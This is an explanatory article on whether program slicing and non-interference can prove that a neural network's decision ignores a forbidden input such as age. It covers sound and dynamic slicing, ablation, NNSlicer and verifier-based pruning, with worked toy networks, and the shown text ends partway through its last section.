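# Can program slicing guarantees bound what influences a neural network's decisions?

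## Program slices, neural networks and what "influence" means

Program slicing is a software engineering technique for finding the parts of a program, called a slice, that may affect a chosen result, called the slicing criterion. If a correctly computed slice omits a statement, that omission proves that the result does not depend on the statement. Neural networks are programs too, and the same kind of proof would be useful for showing, for example, that a credit decision ignores the applicant's age. Most tools for tracing influence inside a network only estimate it from particular runs, so they cannot provide such a proof. Whether slicing's guarantee carries over to networks depends on exactly what it guarantees and on which meaning of "influence" is intended.

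### Slices

Here is a three-line program with two inputs, a and s.

```
1  b = a + 1
2  c = 2 * s
3  d = 3 * b
```

The slicing criterion is the value of d after line 3. Line 3 computes d from b, and line 1 computes b from a, so the slice keeps both lines. Each of these links, where one value is computed from another, is a data dependence. Line 2 computes c, which is not used to compute d, so the slice omits it. The input s does not appear in the slice, so no value of s can change d.

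Program slicing comes from Mark Weiser, a computer scientist who worked at the University of Maryland. Tip (1994), in *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques*, dates the original definition to 1979. Weiser intended slicing for debugging and maintenance. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) pointed out that someone repairing a large, unfamiliar program starts from the wrong behaviour and works backwards to the code behind it, ignoring everything else. A tool could do that tracing automatically. The slicing criterion, which Weiser described as a window, specifies a place in the program and a set of variables to watch there.

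The formal definition in Weiser (1984), the journal version of *Program Slicing*, has two conditions. A slice must be the original program with zero or more statements deleted. Whenever the original program halts on an input, the slice must also halt on that input and show the same sequence of values through the window. Every program is therefore a slice of itself, though not a useful one, because zero deletions are allowed.

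Data dependence doesn't cover every kind of influence. Suppose a program reads X, then sets Z to 1 if X is less than 1 and to 2 otherwise. The test changes no variable, yet it affects Z. This is control dependence, in which one value determines whether or how another is computed. Weiser's method therefore adds such tests to the slice, along with whatever they depend on.

### Sound, precise, and the trouble with "complete"

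An analysis of influence is sound if it never misses a real influence. It may still report influences that do not exist, which are called false alarms. An analysis is more precise when it raises fewer of them.

False alarms are easy to produce. If line 1 of the program is changed to `b = a + s - s`, b still depends only on a, but an algorithm that looks only at which variables each line reads and writes will keep s because it appears on the right-hand side. Weiser gives a similar case, a statement that reads x and writes back the same x. It could safely be removed, but slicers of this kind keep it because they don't analyze what statements compute.

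No algorithm can remove every false alarm. Weiser shows this by putting an arbitrary piece of code before a statement that sets X to 1, then slicing on the final value of X. The smallest slice contains that statement only if the code before it eventually finishes. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore decide whether any piece of code finishes, but this is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Practical slicers instead produce what Weiser calls conservative slices, which are certain to be slices but may contain too many statements.

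The step from "absent" to "proved irrelevant" rests on the Slicing Theorem in Reps and Yang's *The Semantics of Program Slicing*. By this theorem, if a program halts from a given starting state, the program and its slice compute the same sequence of values at every element of the slice. Now suppose no statement in the slice reads s, and the program is run twice from starting states that differ only in s. The slice computes the same values both times, and each run of the full program matches the slice, so the two full runs match each other at every element of the slice.

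The absence of s from a slice shows that s has no influence only if the slicer is sound. If the slicer might have dropped even one statement through which s acts, the program and the slice might produce different results, and the absence of s means only that the slicer failed to find it. The presence of an input in a sound slice proves very little, because that input may matter or may be a false alarm.

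Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, because an analysis that always keeps the entire program never misses anything. In *Soundness and completeness*, Meyer compares this to a bank that stops fraud by rejecting every card transaction. Meyer measures precision as the share of an analyser's reports that are real, and observes that programmers soon abandon a tool when its real warnings are lost among many false ones.

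The word "complete" also causes confusion, because its meaning varies between sources. For Meyer, a sound analysis reports all errors and a complete one reports only errors. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use the words the same way. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University reverses them in its advice on choosing code-analysis tools, where a complete tool finds every violation and a sound one raises no false alarms. Researchers who study the insides of language models look for circuits, subgraphs of a network that account for one of its behaviours. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls a circuit complete if it contains all the nodes that the model uses for the task. This is close to what "sound" means for a slice, except that the researchers check it by experiment. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability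 for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists completeness in the same sense among the field's standard criteria. In neural network verification, according to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), "complete verification" means methods that turn the question into a system of constraints and solve it to prove or disprove the property.

Meyer attributes part of the confusion to the words "sound" and "complete" swapping when the question is reversed. For example, a tool might wrongly label some working code as unreachable. If the tool is meant to warn about bad style, this is a false alarm, which makes the tool incomplete. If it is meant to delete unreachable code, it deletes something the program needs, which makes it unsound. "Missed influences" and "false alarms" are the safest terms because they mean the same thing to everybody.

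### A network written as a program

A feed-forward network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant called a bias. In the most common design, it then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer usually skips the ReLU and gives one score per possible answer.

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, treat such a network as an ordinary program, with an assignment for each weighted sum and an if-statement for each ReLU. Their running example is a tiny credit-approval network with two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age. With readable names in place of their subscripts, its first hidden unit comes out as

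```
h1 = -0.31 * amount + 0.99 * age - 0.63
if h1 < 0: h1 = 0
```

The standard slicing terms apply here unchanged. The assignment gives h1 a data dependence on both amount and age. The if-statement adds a control dependence, because the sign of the sum determines whether the program overwrites h1 with zero. The slicing criterion is one of the output scores. If the designers require the decision to ignore age, age is a forbidden input, and the question is whether it belongs in the slice.

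In one way, these programs are much simpler than the ones Weiser had in mind, because they have no loops. Albarghouthi notes that even for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, the length of the input fixes the number of steps in advance. Every run therefore halts, so the proviso "whenever the program halts" excludes nothing, and the halting-problem argument against finding the smallest slice no longer applies. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can answer the exact question of dependence. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that this problem is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

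In another way, neural networks are harder to slice. Line 2 of the three-line program was easy to discard because nothing connected it to d. In a fully connected network every weight is non-zero, so every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Training also set the weights, so no programmer gave the parts of the network separate purposes.

### What attribution and ablation measure

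People who study trained networks mostly measure influence in other ways. Attribution scores how much each input or component contributed to an output. A simple version is the derivative of the output with respect to one input, taken at one point. Ablation replaces a component's value to see whether the output changes. Wang and colleagues tried several replacements on GPT-2 small, an early language model, while it completed sentences that required it to choose correctly between two names. They describe setting a component's output to zero, replacing it with its average over a reference set of sentences, and substituting its value from a run on a different sentence, the last only along chosen paths through the network. To score this last method, they measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two names and averaged it over many sentences generated from 15 templates.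 Because these experiments intervene on the network, they show cause and effect, but only for the sentences and replacement values they used. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods of finding circuits, which typically rely on heuristics or approximations and give no provable guarantee over a continuous range of inputs.

### Non-interference

Computer security has a precise definition of "does not depend on". Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 under the name non-interference. In the version for programs given by *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a program takes a secret input and a public input, and non-interference requires that any two runs with the same public input produce the same public output, whatever the secrets were. Wurm carries the definition over to networks. Let P be the set of permitted coordinates, let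 all others be forbidden, and write x_P for the permitted part of an input x. A network N satisfies non-interference if

for all x and x′: if x_P = x′_P, then N(x) = N(x′).

Non-interference is a property of pairs of runs, so no single run can violate it. One pair with different outputs refutes it, but a proof has to cover all pairs, at least within a stated input domain. The two-run argument from the Slicing Theorem has this form, so a sound slice that contains no forbidden input proves non-interference. Static proofs of this kind are normal for ordinary programs. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) describes static analysis, which approximates the flow of information before the program runs, as the usual way to establish non-interference.

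For trained networks Wurm thinks the exact condition is the wrong one to ask for. If the forbidden input correlates with anything at all in the training data, the network will pick up some dependence on it, typically far too small to matter, and will fail. This seems right, at least for networks that nobody has specially built to pass. What practitioners want is a condition with a tolerance. Approximate non-interference, with tolerance ε, requires that

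for all x and x′: if x_P = x′_P, then |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ ε,

where the inequality applies to each output score separately. Setting ε to zero gives back the exact condition.

A different way to relax it is to look only at the decision. Write class(N(x)) for the answer with the highest score. The condition becomes

for all x and x′: if x_P = x′_P, then class(N(x)) = class(N(x′)).

This is essentially Urban and colleagues' causal fairness. They call an input unused if, with the permitted inputs held fixed, changing its value never changes which outcomes are possible. In their credit example, amount and age are both scaled from 0 to 1. A request for 0.5 succeeds at every age, so age is unused there. A request for 0.75 succeeds only below age 0.51, so age is used there.

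Exact non-interference implies both relaxed conditions, but neither implies the other. Two scores can change a lot, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, without changing the decision. If the scores are 0.501 and 0.499, a change of 0.002 in each can swap them and change the decision. A tolerance of ε guarantees the same decision only where the winning score leads by more than 2ε, because the winner can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε.

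### Four questions in one word

"Does s influence the output?" can mean at least four things.

| | Whether at all | How much |
|---|---|---|
| On this run | With this run's other inputs held fixed, does changing s change the output? | How large is the change? |
| On any run | Is there any input at which changing s changes the output? | What is the largest change over all inputs? |

Slicing has a version for each row. Weiser's slices are static, meaning they hold for every input, so they belong in the bottom row. Binkley and Gallagher explain in *Program Slicing* that a dynamic slice, which belongs in the top row, is computed for one fixed input, which makes it smaller but means it gives no information about other inputs. Attribution scores belong at the top right. Ablation also belongs in the top row, even when researchers average it over thousands of runs, because the average describes only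 the runs they chose. Non-interference belongs at the bottom left and its approximate form at the bottom right.

A "yes" in one row of the table implies a "yes" in the rows below, since one run on which s changes the output shows that s can matter, but a "no" doesn't carry down in the same way. The columns are easier to connect, at least in the bottom row. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) shows that, for several standard measures of how much a program leaks about its secrets, a leak of at most zero is equivalent to non-interference. There is no similar equivalence for a single run, because a derivative of zero at one point means only that the output is flat there, and it may rise steeply a short distance away.

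### Two small networks

Two networks small enough to check by hand separate these cases. Both have a permitted input a and a forbidden input s. Network A is

N_A(a, s) = ReLU(a + s) − ReLU(−a − s) − ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s).

Network A has four hidden units. The input s feeds all four, with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and all four feed the output, but the output always equals a. This is because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), an identity that *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses to replace a unit that has no activation function with a pair of ReLU units. If z ≥ 0, the first term is z and the second is 0; if z < 0, the first is 0 and the second is −(−z) = z. Setting z = a + s shows that the first two terms of Network A add up to a + s. Setting z = s shows that the last two add up to −s, so the total is a.

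For a = 2 and s = 3, the four terms give 5 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 2, and changing s to −3 gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 3 = 2. Network A satisfies exact non-interference over all real inputs, even though every connection from s has a non-zero weight. It is `a + s - s` in network form, so any analysis that reports an influence of s on its output has produced a false positive.

Network B is

N_B(a, s) = a + 10·ReLU(s − 0.9).

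As a program it takes three lines.

```
h = s - 0.9
if h < 0: h = 0
y = a + 10 * h
```

In a strictly layered network, the value a cannot connect directly to the output, but a pair of ReLU units can pass it through unchanged because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. When s is at most 0.9, h is zero and the output is a. When s is above 0.9, the output is a + 10(s − 0.9), so s = 0.95 adds 0.5 and s = 1 adds 1.

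If s ranges from 0 to 1, exact non-interference fails, because the output is a when s = 0 and a + 1 when s = 1. The approximate form holds only if the tolerance is at least 1. If s is at most 0.9, the exact form holds. If s can reach 1 and an output above 0.5 triggers an alarm, whether the forbidden input s can switch the decision depends on a. When a = 0.2, it can, because raising s from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.2 to 1.2. When a = 0.6, the output is already above 0.5 and s can only increase it, so the alarm is triggered whatever the value of s.

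The danger here is missing an influence. If someone tests Network B on twenty inputs, with s drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, there is about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that none of them falls in the region where s matters. If the test data contain no value of s above 0.9, the output will equal a on every run, however many runs there are.

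## How program slices are computed, and what soundness costs

Most slicers first turn the program into a dependence graph, whose arrows lead from each statement to the statements that depend on it. They then follow the arrows backwards from the slicing criterion and include everything they reach in the slice. The following program has two inputs, a and s, and s is the forbidden one.

```
1  t = a + 1
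2  log = 2 * s
3  if s > 0.9:
4      k = 3
   else:
5      k = 3
6  y = k * t
```

The criterion is the value of y after line 6. Both arms of the branch set k to 3, so y always equals 3(a + 1). The slice will still contain s, even though s has no influence on y.

### Building the graph and walking back

Reps and Yang draw a data dependence arrow from an assignment to every statement that may read the assigned value, meaning that execution can get from one to the other without passing another assignment to the same variable. Control dependence arrows run from a test to the statements directly inside its branches. The starting values of the inputs have nodes of their own. In the program above, these arrows arrive at each line:

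| Line | Data dependence on | Control dependence on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | input a | none |
| 2 | input s | none |
| 3 | input s | none |
| 4 | none | line 3, when true |
| 5 | none | line 3, when false |
| 6 | lines 1, 4 and 5 | none |

The walk starts at line 6 and reaches lines 1, 4 and 5. From line 1 it continues to the input a. Lines 4 and 5 assign constants, so they depend on no data, but line 3 determines which of them runs, and it reads the input s. The slice therefore contains both inputs and lines 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. It excludes only line 2, because no line that affects y reads log.

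This slice includes s as a false positive because the graph records that line 3 chooses between two assignments to k, but not the values they assign.

Weiser's original method carries a set of relevant variables backwards through the program instead of using a dependence graph. If a line assigns a relevant variable, the line joins the slice, and the variables it reads replace the one it assigns. Here the set starts as {y} and becomes {k, t} before line 6. Each arm of the branch removes k, leaving {t}, and the test then adds s. Line 2 changes nothing because log is not in the set, and before line 1 the set is {a, s}. This gives the same slice as the graph. The graph is more convenient for repeated use. According to Binkley and Gallagher, building it takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of statements, and each walk then takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

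### Why the walk gives a guarantee

Weiser's definition requires a slice to halt whenever the original program does, with the same values at the criterion. To see why the walk achieves this, we can run the program and its slice on the same input, one on which the original halts, and compare only the lines they share. If we assume the runs differ somewhere on those lines, we can examine the earliest difference.

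If a shared line computes different values in the two runs, it must have read different values. Every assignment that could have supplied those values has an arrow to the line, so the slice contains them all, and the runs must already have differed at one of them. If a shared line runs in only one of the programs, the test that controls it must have come out differently. That test also has an arrow to the line, so the slice contains it, and again the runs differed earlier. Both cases contradict the choice of the earliest difference, so the runs never differ on a shared line. The slice also halts, because its loop tests come out as they did in the original, which halted.

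The argument requires only that the graph has no missing arrows. Extra arrows just make the slice bigger, so slicers add an arrow whenever they cannot rule out a dependence.

The condition about halting matters because a slice can omit a loop that never ends. Binkley and Gallagher give a program with an endless loop followed by the assignment c = 2. The slice on the final value of c contains only that assignment, which the original program never reaches. A forbidden input can likewise determine whether a program produces an output without appearing in the slice. If the loop `while s > 0.9: pass` precedes the single line `y = a`, the slice on y omits s, although the program never produces y when s is above 0.9.

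Some slicers close the gap by keeping any loop that might run forever. *Semantic Correctness of Dependence-Based Slicing for Interprocedural, Possibly Nonterminating Programs* (Masud and Lisper, 2020) proves that slices with and without this protection are correct for programs with several procedures. Earlier proofs covered either single procedures or one particular slicing method. Feed-forward networks always halt, so slices without the protection are enough for them.

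### Why the smallest slice is out of reach

Weiser's halting-problem argument rules out an algorithm that always finds the smallest slice. The false alarm in the six-line program, however, does not involve loops. To drop line 3, a slicer would have to prove that both arms give k the same value. That is easy to see in this program, but the arms could contain any computation.

No algorithm can always determine whether a test on s affects k in programs with whole-number arithmetic, even programs without loops. Suppose one branch of the test sets k to 0, and the other sets k to 1 if some polynomial in the remaining inputs equals zero and to 0 otherwise. The test then affects k exactly when the polynomial has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial. For ReLU networks, the question can be answered exactly, though often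 slowly, because their arithmetic is piecewise linear.

False alarms can also arise when every arrow in the graph is genuine, because influence can pass along each link in a chain without passing along the whole chain. Weiser's example is a loop with two branches. One branch copies A into B and sets X to 1; the other copies B into C and sets Y to 2. The value of C decides which branch runs next, and the program finally prints X + Y. A can reach C only if both branches have run, and by then X + Y is 3 and stays 3. So A cannot affect the result, but the walk still keeps A because it follows the chain from A to B to C to the test.

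*Program Slicing for Modern Programming Languages* (Galindo Jiménez, 2024) proves that no algorithm can settle certain questions about data dependence, including in programs with function calls and composite data structures. With arrays, whether a write to one element can affect a later read depends on whether the two index expressions can ever be equal. The safe default is to treat an assignment to any element as both a write to the whole array and a read of it. The assignment counts as a read because the other elements keep their old values, so earlier writes to them must stay in the slice.

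A slicer can still soundly remove some of these false alarms by doing more work. Suppose a loop writes to X[2i] and reads from X[2i + 1]. Binkley and Gallagher describe a test that checks whether the greatest common divisor of the two multipliers, here 2, divides the difference between the offsets, here 1. It does not, so the two indices are never equal and the slicer can leave the arrow out. When the divisor does divide the difference, the test is inconclusive and the arrow stays. In the six-line program, an optimiser that tracks constants, as many compilers do, would find that k is 3 after either arm and rewrite line 6 as `y = 3 * t`. The slice of the rewritten program would not contain s.

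### How large sound slices are

Binkley, Gold and Harman measured how large conservative slices are in *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007). They used three slicing algorithms to compute every slice of 43 programs, the largest with 136,000 lines. They also varied how the slicer treated pointers, the fields of data structures, and code that never runs. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under one-third of the program.

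When two places in a program call the same procedure, a slicer that doesn't track which call it entered from can leave through the other, following a route that no execution could take. Slicers that took this shortcut produced slices 50 per cent larger, which would raise the average from about a third of the program to about half.

If the slicer is sound, around two-thirds of an average program provably has no effect on a given point in it. This figure looks much better for proving independence than for debugging, where the usual complaint is that the remaining third of a large program is still a lot to read. Weiser had already found some code with no effect on any output. In 19 compilers written by students, an average of about nine statements per compiler appeared in no slice on any output statement. Most were empty subroutines or loops that gathered statistics the compiler never printed.

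### Smaller slices that can miss an influence

Researchers have found several ways to get much smaller slices, and a second program shows what they give up.

```
1  k = 3
2  if s > 0.9:
3      k = 4
4  y = k * a
```

This time s affects y. With a = 2, y is 6 when s is 0.5 and 8 when s is 0.95. The static slice on y correctly keeps all four lines and s.

A dynamic slicer records one run and follows only the dependences that occurred in it. At s = 0.5, line 3 never runs, and line 4 reads the value of k set on line 1. The dynamic slice therefore contains lines 1 and 4 and excludes s. Those two lines reproduce y = 6, which is all the slice is guaranteed to do. But raising s to 0.95 would have changed the output, so a dynamic slice can miss an influence even in the run it was computed from.

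Dynamic slices can be much smaller than the runs they come from. In *Dynamic Slicing for Android*, Azim, Alavi and colleagues built a slicer for phone apps and tested it on 60 popular ones. Runs averaged 14,491 executed instructions and slices averaged 44, or 0.3 per cent. Someone looking for the cause of a crash needs to explain only one run, so it matters little to them that the slice is restricted to that run.

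Merging the slices of many runs helps only if the runs reach the right inputs. Without a run above 0.9, the merged slice of the second program still lacks s. The union of two dynamic slices also need not be a valid dynamic slice, a known result from which De Lucia, Harman and colleagues start in *Unions of Slices are not Slices*. Static slices computed from a dependence graph avoid this problem, since Reps and Yang prove that the union of two such slices is exactly the slice for both criteria together.

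Thin slicing covers all inputs but follows fewer kinds of dependence. A thin slice, as defined in *Thin Slicing* (Sridharan, Fink and Bodík, 2007), keeps only the statements that compute a value or copy it towards the criterion. It leaves out control dependences and the code that determines which object in memory a pointer refers to. In one example, a Java program prints "Joh" as the first name of John Doe. The ordinary slice contains all the code shown in the paper, whereas the thin slice has six statements, including the faulty one that cuts the name too short. In simulated debugging tasks, a programmer using thin slices would have inspected 3.3 times fewer statements before finding the right one, and in program-understanding tasks 9.4 times fewer.

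On the second program, thin slicing keeps lines 1, 3 and 4 and drops the test, so it misses s on every input. Sridharan and colleagues accept such omissions because the important tests are usually close to the thin slice in the source code, where a programmer will notice them. Users can also expand a thin slice gradually into the ordinary one. Neither remedy helps someone who wants to infer independence from the thin slice alone. ReLU networks are an exception as far as control dependence goes, because the if-statement in a ReLU tests the same variable that it overwrites, so data dependences alone lead back to everything the test depends on.

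*Probabilistic Slicing for Predictive Impact Analysis* takes a less drastic approach to large slices. It starts from a static forward slice, which contains the statements that a change may affect, and scores each statement by relevance. Developers can look at the highest-scoring statements first without having to remove any from the slice.

### Deleting lines and running the tests

Observation-based slicing removes code by trial and error instead of analysing dependences. The tool deletes a few neighbouring lines, rebuilds the program, runs the tests and compares the values at the criterion with those of the original. If they match, the tool keeps the deletion. It repeats this until it can delete nothing more. Ablation applies much the same idea to the components of a network.

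*ORBS* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method to slice systems written in several languages at once, which ordinary slicers could not handle. ORBS needs no knowledge of any language because the existing compilers reject deletions that leave broken code. It tries deleting up to three adjacent lines together because some lines can only be deleted as a group. In the second program, deleting line 2 or line 3 alone leaves a syntax error, but deleting both works. If no test has s above 0.9, deleting the branch leaves every value of y unchanged, so ORBS removes both the branch and s.

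Their largest trial used bash, a command-line shell with about 118,000 lines of source code in eight languages. The criterion was a variable holding the result of converting text to a number. The tests exercised bash's arithmetic and reached that point in the code 80,425 times. The team let ORBS delete lines from two source files totalling 10,804 lines, and it removed 9,417, leaving 13 per cent. This took 42,793 compilations, 5,370 test runs and almost six hours on an ordinary PC. When they compared only the first 100 values of the variable, 8 per cent of the lines remained, or 7 per cent when ORBS could also delete lines from one or two more files.

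These percentages are not directly comparable with the one-third for static slices, because they come from selected files and a single criterion. They also depend heavily on the tests. One of the added files matches patterns in file names, a feature the arithmetic tests never use. ORBS deleted all of it except six lines that the compiler required. The deletion is correct for those tests, but ORBS would have made it even if file-name matching could affect the variable in other runs.

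Deleting several lines together can change a program's behavior even if deleting each one alone does not. An older technique, critical slicing, overlooks this. It tests the deletion of each line separately, always from the complete program, and then removes all the lines whose individual deletion made no difference. Binkley and colleagues compared it with ORBS on ten programs and 37 criteria. Of the 37 critical slices, 26 were invalid because they either failed to compile or gave different values on the tests used to make them. For example, suppose two variables a and b start at zero, and a program sets each of them to 1, divides 5 by a + b, and checks whether the result is positive. Removing either assignment leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both causes a division by zero. ORBS avoids this mistake because it tests each deletion with its earlier deletions already in place.

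### Proving that a program ignores an input

Slicing is one of several analyses that can show an input to be irrelevant. Input data usage analysis, a 2018 framework, unifies them. Its original purpose was to catch data science programs that accidentally ignore part of their data. In a well-known case, a programming error excluded some of the data from the analysis in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt and growth.

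An input is unused if changing it alone never changes which outcomes are possible. The definition follows Urban and colleagues' fairness condition, except that running forever also counts as an outcome. For a deterministic program that always halts, being unused amounts to non-interference for that input.

Under this definition, an analysis that considers runs the program doesn't have can wrongly conclude that an input is unused. Sound analyses normally include such extra runs, because if the larger set contains nothing bad, neither does the real one. But suppose a program copies s to its output, with s either 0 or 1. Its real runs go from 0 to 0 and from 1 to 1. If the analysis adds runs from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, each output becomes possible from each value of s, so s looks unused. The framework avoids this by grouping the runs by outcome before it approximates anything. An input is unused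 if every outcome that can occur has a group containing all the values of that input. This grouping is exact, and the practical analyses derived from it are approximations that may call an unused input used, but never the reverse.

Its running example is a program meant to decide whether a student has passed English, maths and science. The program has two mistakes. The check on the English result changes nothing that affects the decision, and the check meant for science checks maths again. The English and science results are therefore unused. Three kinds of analysis give different answers about which results are unused.

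| Analysis | Inputs it proves unused | Still sound if the program may run forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow, with all inputs marked secret | none | no |
| Strong liveness | science | yes |
| Dependency analysis similar to slicing | English and science | no |

Secure information flow analysis tracks whether secret values can reach the output. If every input is marked secret, it can only establish that the program uses none of them, which is false here because maths affects the output. Marking one input at a time would give a separate answer for each, but would require one analysis per input. Checking a single forbidden input would therefore take only one analysis.

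Strong liveness is a compiler analysis that works backwards from the output. It keeps a variable if the program uses it to compute a variable already kept, or if it appears anywhere other than in an assignment. It therefore keeps the variables in every test, even a test that affects nothing, which is why it keeps the variable English. This is imprecise, but it also makes the analysis safe for programs that may not halt, because loop tests are included.

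The analysis closest to slicing treats a test as relevant only if the statements under it change something that matters or use another variable. It therefore reports the variable English as unused, but it can also do this for a variable whose only role is to decide whether a loop ends. Treating all loop tests as relevant would fix this. Combined with a method for dividing arrays into segments, the analysis can also find unused parts of an input. In a program whose loop over a list of grades mistakenly starts at the second entry, it reports that the first grade is unused.

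All three analyses can prove non-use for a program that halts, but none would prove it for s in the six-line program at the start of this section. Like a slicer, they are based on where variables appear, and s appears in a test that controls assignments to k. Avoiding that false alarm requires analyzing the variables' values.

### Soundiness

The proofs behind these methods apply to small languages. Reps and Yang allow only simple variables, assignments, conditionals and while loops. Real languages have many more features, and according to Galindo Jiménez, even arrays and exceptions still lack an efficient representation in dependence graphs, and sometimes a complete one.

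*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto in *Communications of the ACM*, could name no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoided deliberately unsound choices. It proposed the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers most of a language soundly but skips certain features that experts know to be difficult. In JavaScript, for example, `eval` runs a piece of text as code, and a typical analysis assumes that `eval` does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Java tools often make similar assumptions about code written in other languages and about reflection, which lets a program choose classes and methods by name while it runs. Many tools for C ignore jumps from one function into another.

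A sound treatment exists for all of these, at least in principle. When a program calls a procedure whose code is missing, Weiser's approach is to assume that the call reads and changes every variable it could reach. The same assumption about `eval` would connect almost everything in the program with almost everything else. According to the manifesto, this destroys precision, which then makes the analysis too slow because it has to compute and store enormous results.

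They also think that most users don't need soundness. An editor that suggests completions or a tool that hunts for bugs is useful even if it misses some cases. Meyer considers a missed error worse than a false alarm, but accepts soundiness as a practical stage in building a tool, since developers add support for a language one feature at a time. The manifesto does call on researchers to state which features their analyses skip and to check how much this matters for the programs they study. For example, few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely, so an analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" may guarantee nothing about most of the programs people care about.

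Someone certifying that a decision does not depend on a forbidden input can tolerate less unsoundness, because the input could influence the decision through a single language feature that the slicer skips. The arithmetic of a feed-forward network has no such features, since it consists only of sums, products with fixed weights and simple tests. But the software around the network, which reads an applicant's file and turns it into numbers, may well contain several.

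## Slicing a network along its connections

A feed-forward network can be read directly as a dependence graph, with the inputs, hidden units and output scores as nodes and the non-zero weights as arrows. If the first hidden layer is dense, with no weight equal to zero, the slice for an output contains all the inputs once the backward walk reaches any unit in that layer. This happens for every output, so the slice can't be used to identify which inputs matter.

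Slicing Network A along its connections returns both inputs, a and s, even though the output always equals a. Slicing Network B also returns both inputs, but correctly, because s affects the output above 0.9, so the connections alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Extra layers make it even harder for a slice to exclude an input. A network with six hidden layers of 50 units has 50⁶ paths, or about 15.6 billion, from each input to each output. The slice excludes an input only if every path from it to the output contains a weight of exactly zero. Ordinary training almost never produces such a weight, and even a weight of 0.000001 counts as a connection.

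### A threshold in place of a proof

One response is to keep only the connections that matter most. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tool called NNSlicer. The paper defines a slice as the neurons and connections whose contribution to chosen outputs, on chosen inputs, exceeds a preset threshold.

NNSlicer first runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's average value. It then runs the input of interest and notes how far each neuron departs from its average. Finally it works backwards from the output. Suppose neuron n is a weighted sum, and neuron i feeds it with weight wᵢ. Writing Δ for a departure from the average and Cₙ for the contribution already assigned to n, the local contribution of i is

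cᵢ = Cₙ × Δn × wᵢ × Δi.

NNSlicer adds only the sign of cᵢ to neuron i's total, because the sizes are not comparable between different kinds of layer. Before adding the signs, it sorts the local contributions by size and discards the smallest, as long as their combined effect on n stays below a threshold θ. It repeats this layer by layer, sums the totals across inputs if there are several of interest, and keeps whatever ends with a non-zero total.

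The team tested the tool on three tasks, using image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. One was detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. They trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the slice alone, and flagged an image when the two disagreed. Averaged over 17 kinds of attack, the detector caught every adversarial image, and 83 per cent of the images it flagged were adversarial, compared with 67 per cent for an earlier method that traced paths through the network.

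They pruned the connections that contributed least to a chosen subset of the classes. With 55 per cent of the weights removed and no retraining, accuracy on those classes was still around 80 per cent. To protect the model from theft, they hid the half of the weights that mattered most for certain classes. An attacker who retrained the rest on 50,000 images stayed below 10 per cent accuracy on the protected classes, while every other way of choosing which weights to hide let the attacker exceed 30 per cent.

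The rule can miss real influences, so it offers no guarantee, but none of these jobs needs one. Suppose NNSlicer profiles Network B, with a feeding the output directly, on inputs where a and s are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The averages are 0.5 for a, 0.005 for h and 0.55 for the output y. On the input a = 0.8, s = 0.91, h is 0.01 and y is 0.9. The weighted departure of a is 0.3 and that of h is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, which is under 6 per cent of y. With θ at 10 per cent, NNSlicer discards h and therefore s, even though raising s to 1 would double the output from 0.9 to 1.8.

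Setting θ to zero doesn't fix this. At s = 0.905, h equals its average, so its contribution is zero, even though the output is rising ten times as fast as s there. At s = 0.5 the ReLU is off, and NNSlicer assigns no contribution to the input of a ReLU that is off. Contributions can also cancel when they are added across images. A neuron that scores +1 on one image and −1 on another totals zero and leaves the slice, even though it mattered for both.

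Zhang and colleagues do not present their slices as proofs of independence. Their open questions include static slicing and whether a discriminatory attribute such as race or gender can be sliced out of a trained model. Their method can't determine whether such an attribute has been removed.

Later tools moved further from Weiser's idea. In *NeuSemSlice*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) describe network slicing as scoring each neuron and keeping the top k in each layer. A top-k rule discards the same share of neurons however much they matter. In a pilot study on an image classifier, they tested five scores by setting groups of neurons to zero. When they ranked neurons by average activation over the whole dataset, zeroing the neurons in the top 20–30 per cent did more damage than zeroing the higher-ranked neurons in the top 10–20 per cent.

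Zhou and colleagues concluded that ranking neurons once for the whole dataset works badly. NeuSemSlice ranks them separately for each class, compares the selected neurons with their whole layer to check that they represent it, and merges the results. It is useful for maintaining models. When a model needed correcting, NeuSemSlice retrained 61 per cent of the parameters on average, and it beat the baselines at adding new classes without losing old ones. Here, "slice" is mainly a name for the important part of a network.

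### Removing only what a verifier proves redundant

*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) also makes networks smaller, but removes a neuron only when a solver has proved that its removal is safe. The simplest case is a ReLU neuron whose input never changes sign over the input domain. The neuron always outputs zero if its input is never positive, and copies its input if it is never negative. Either way the neuron is linear, so its weights can be folded into the next layer and the neuron can be removed without changing any output.

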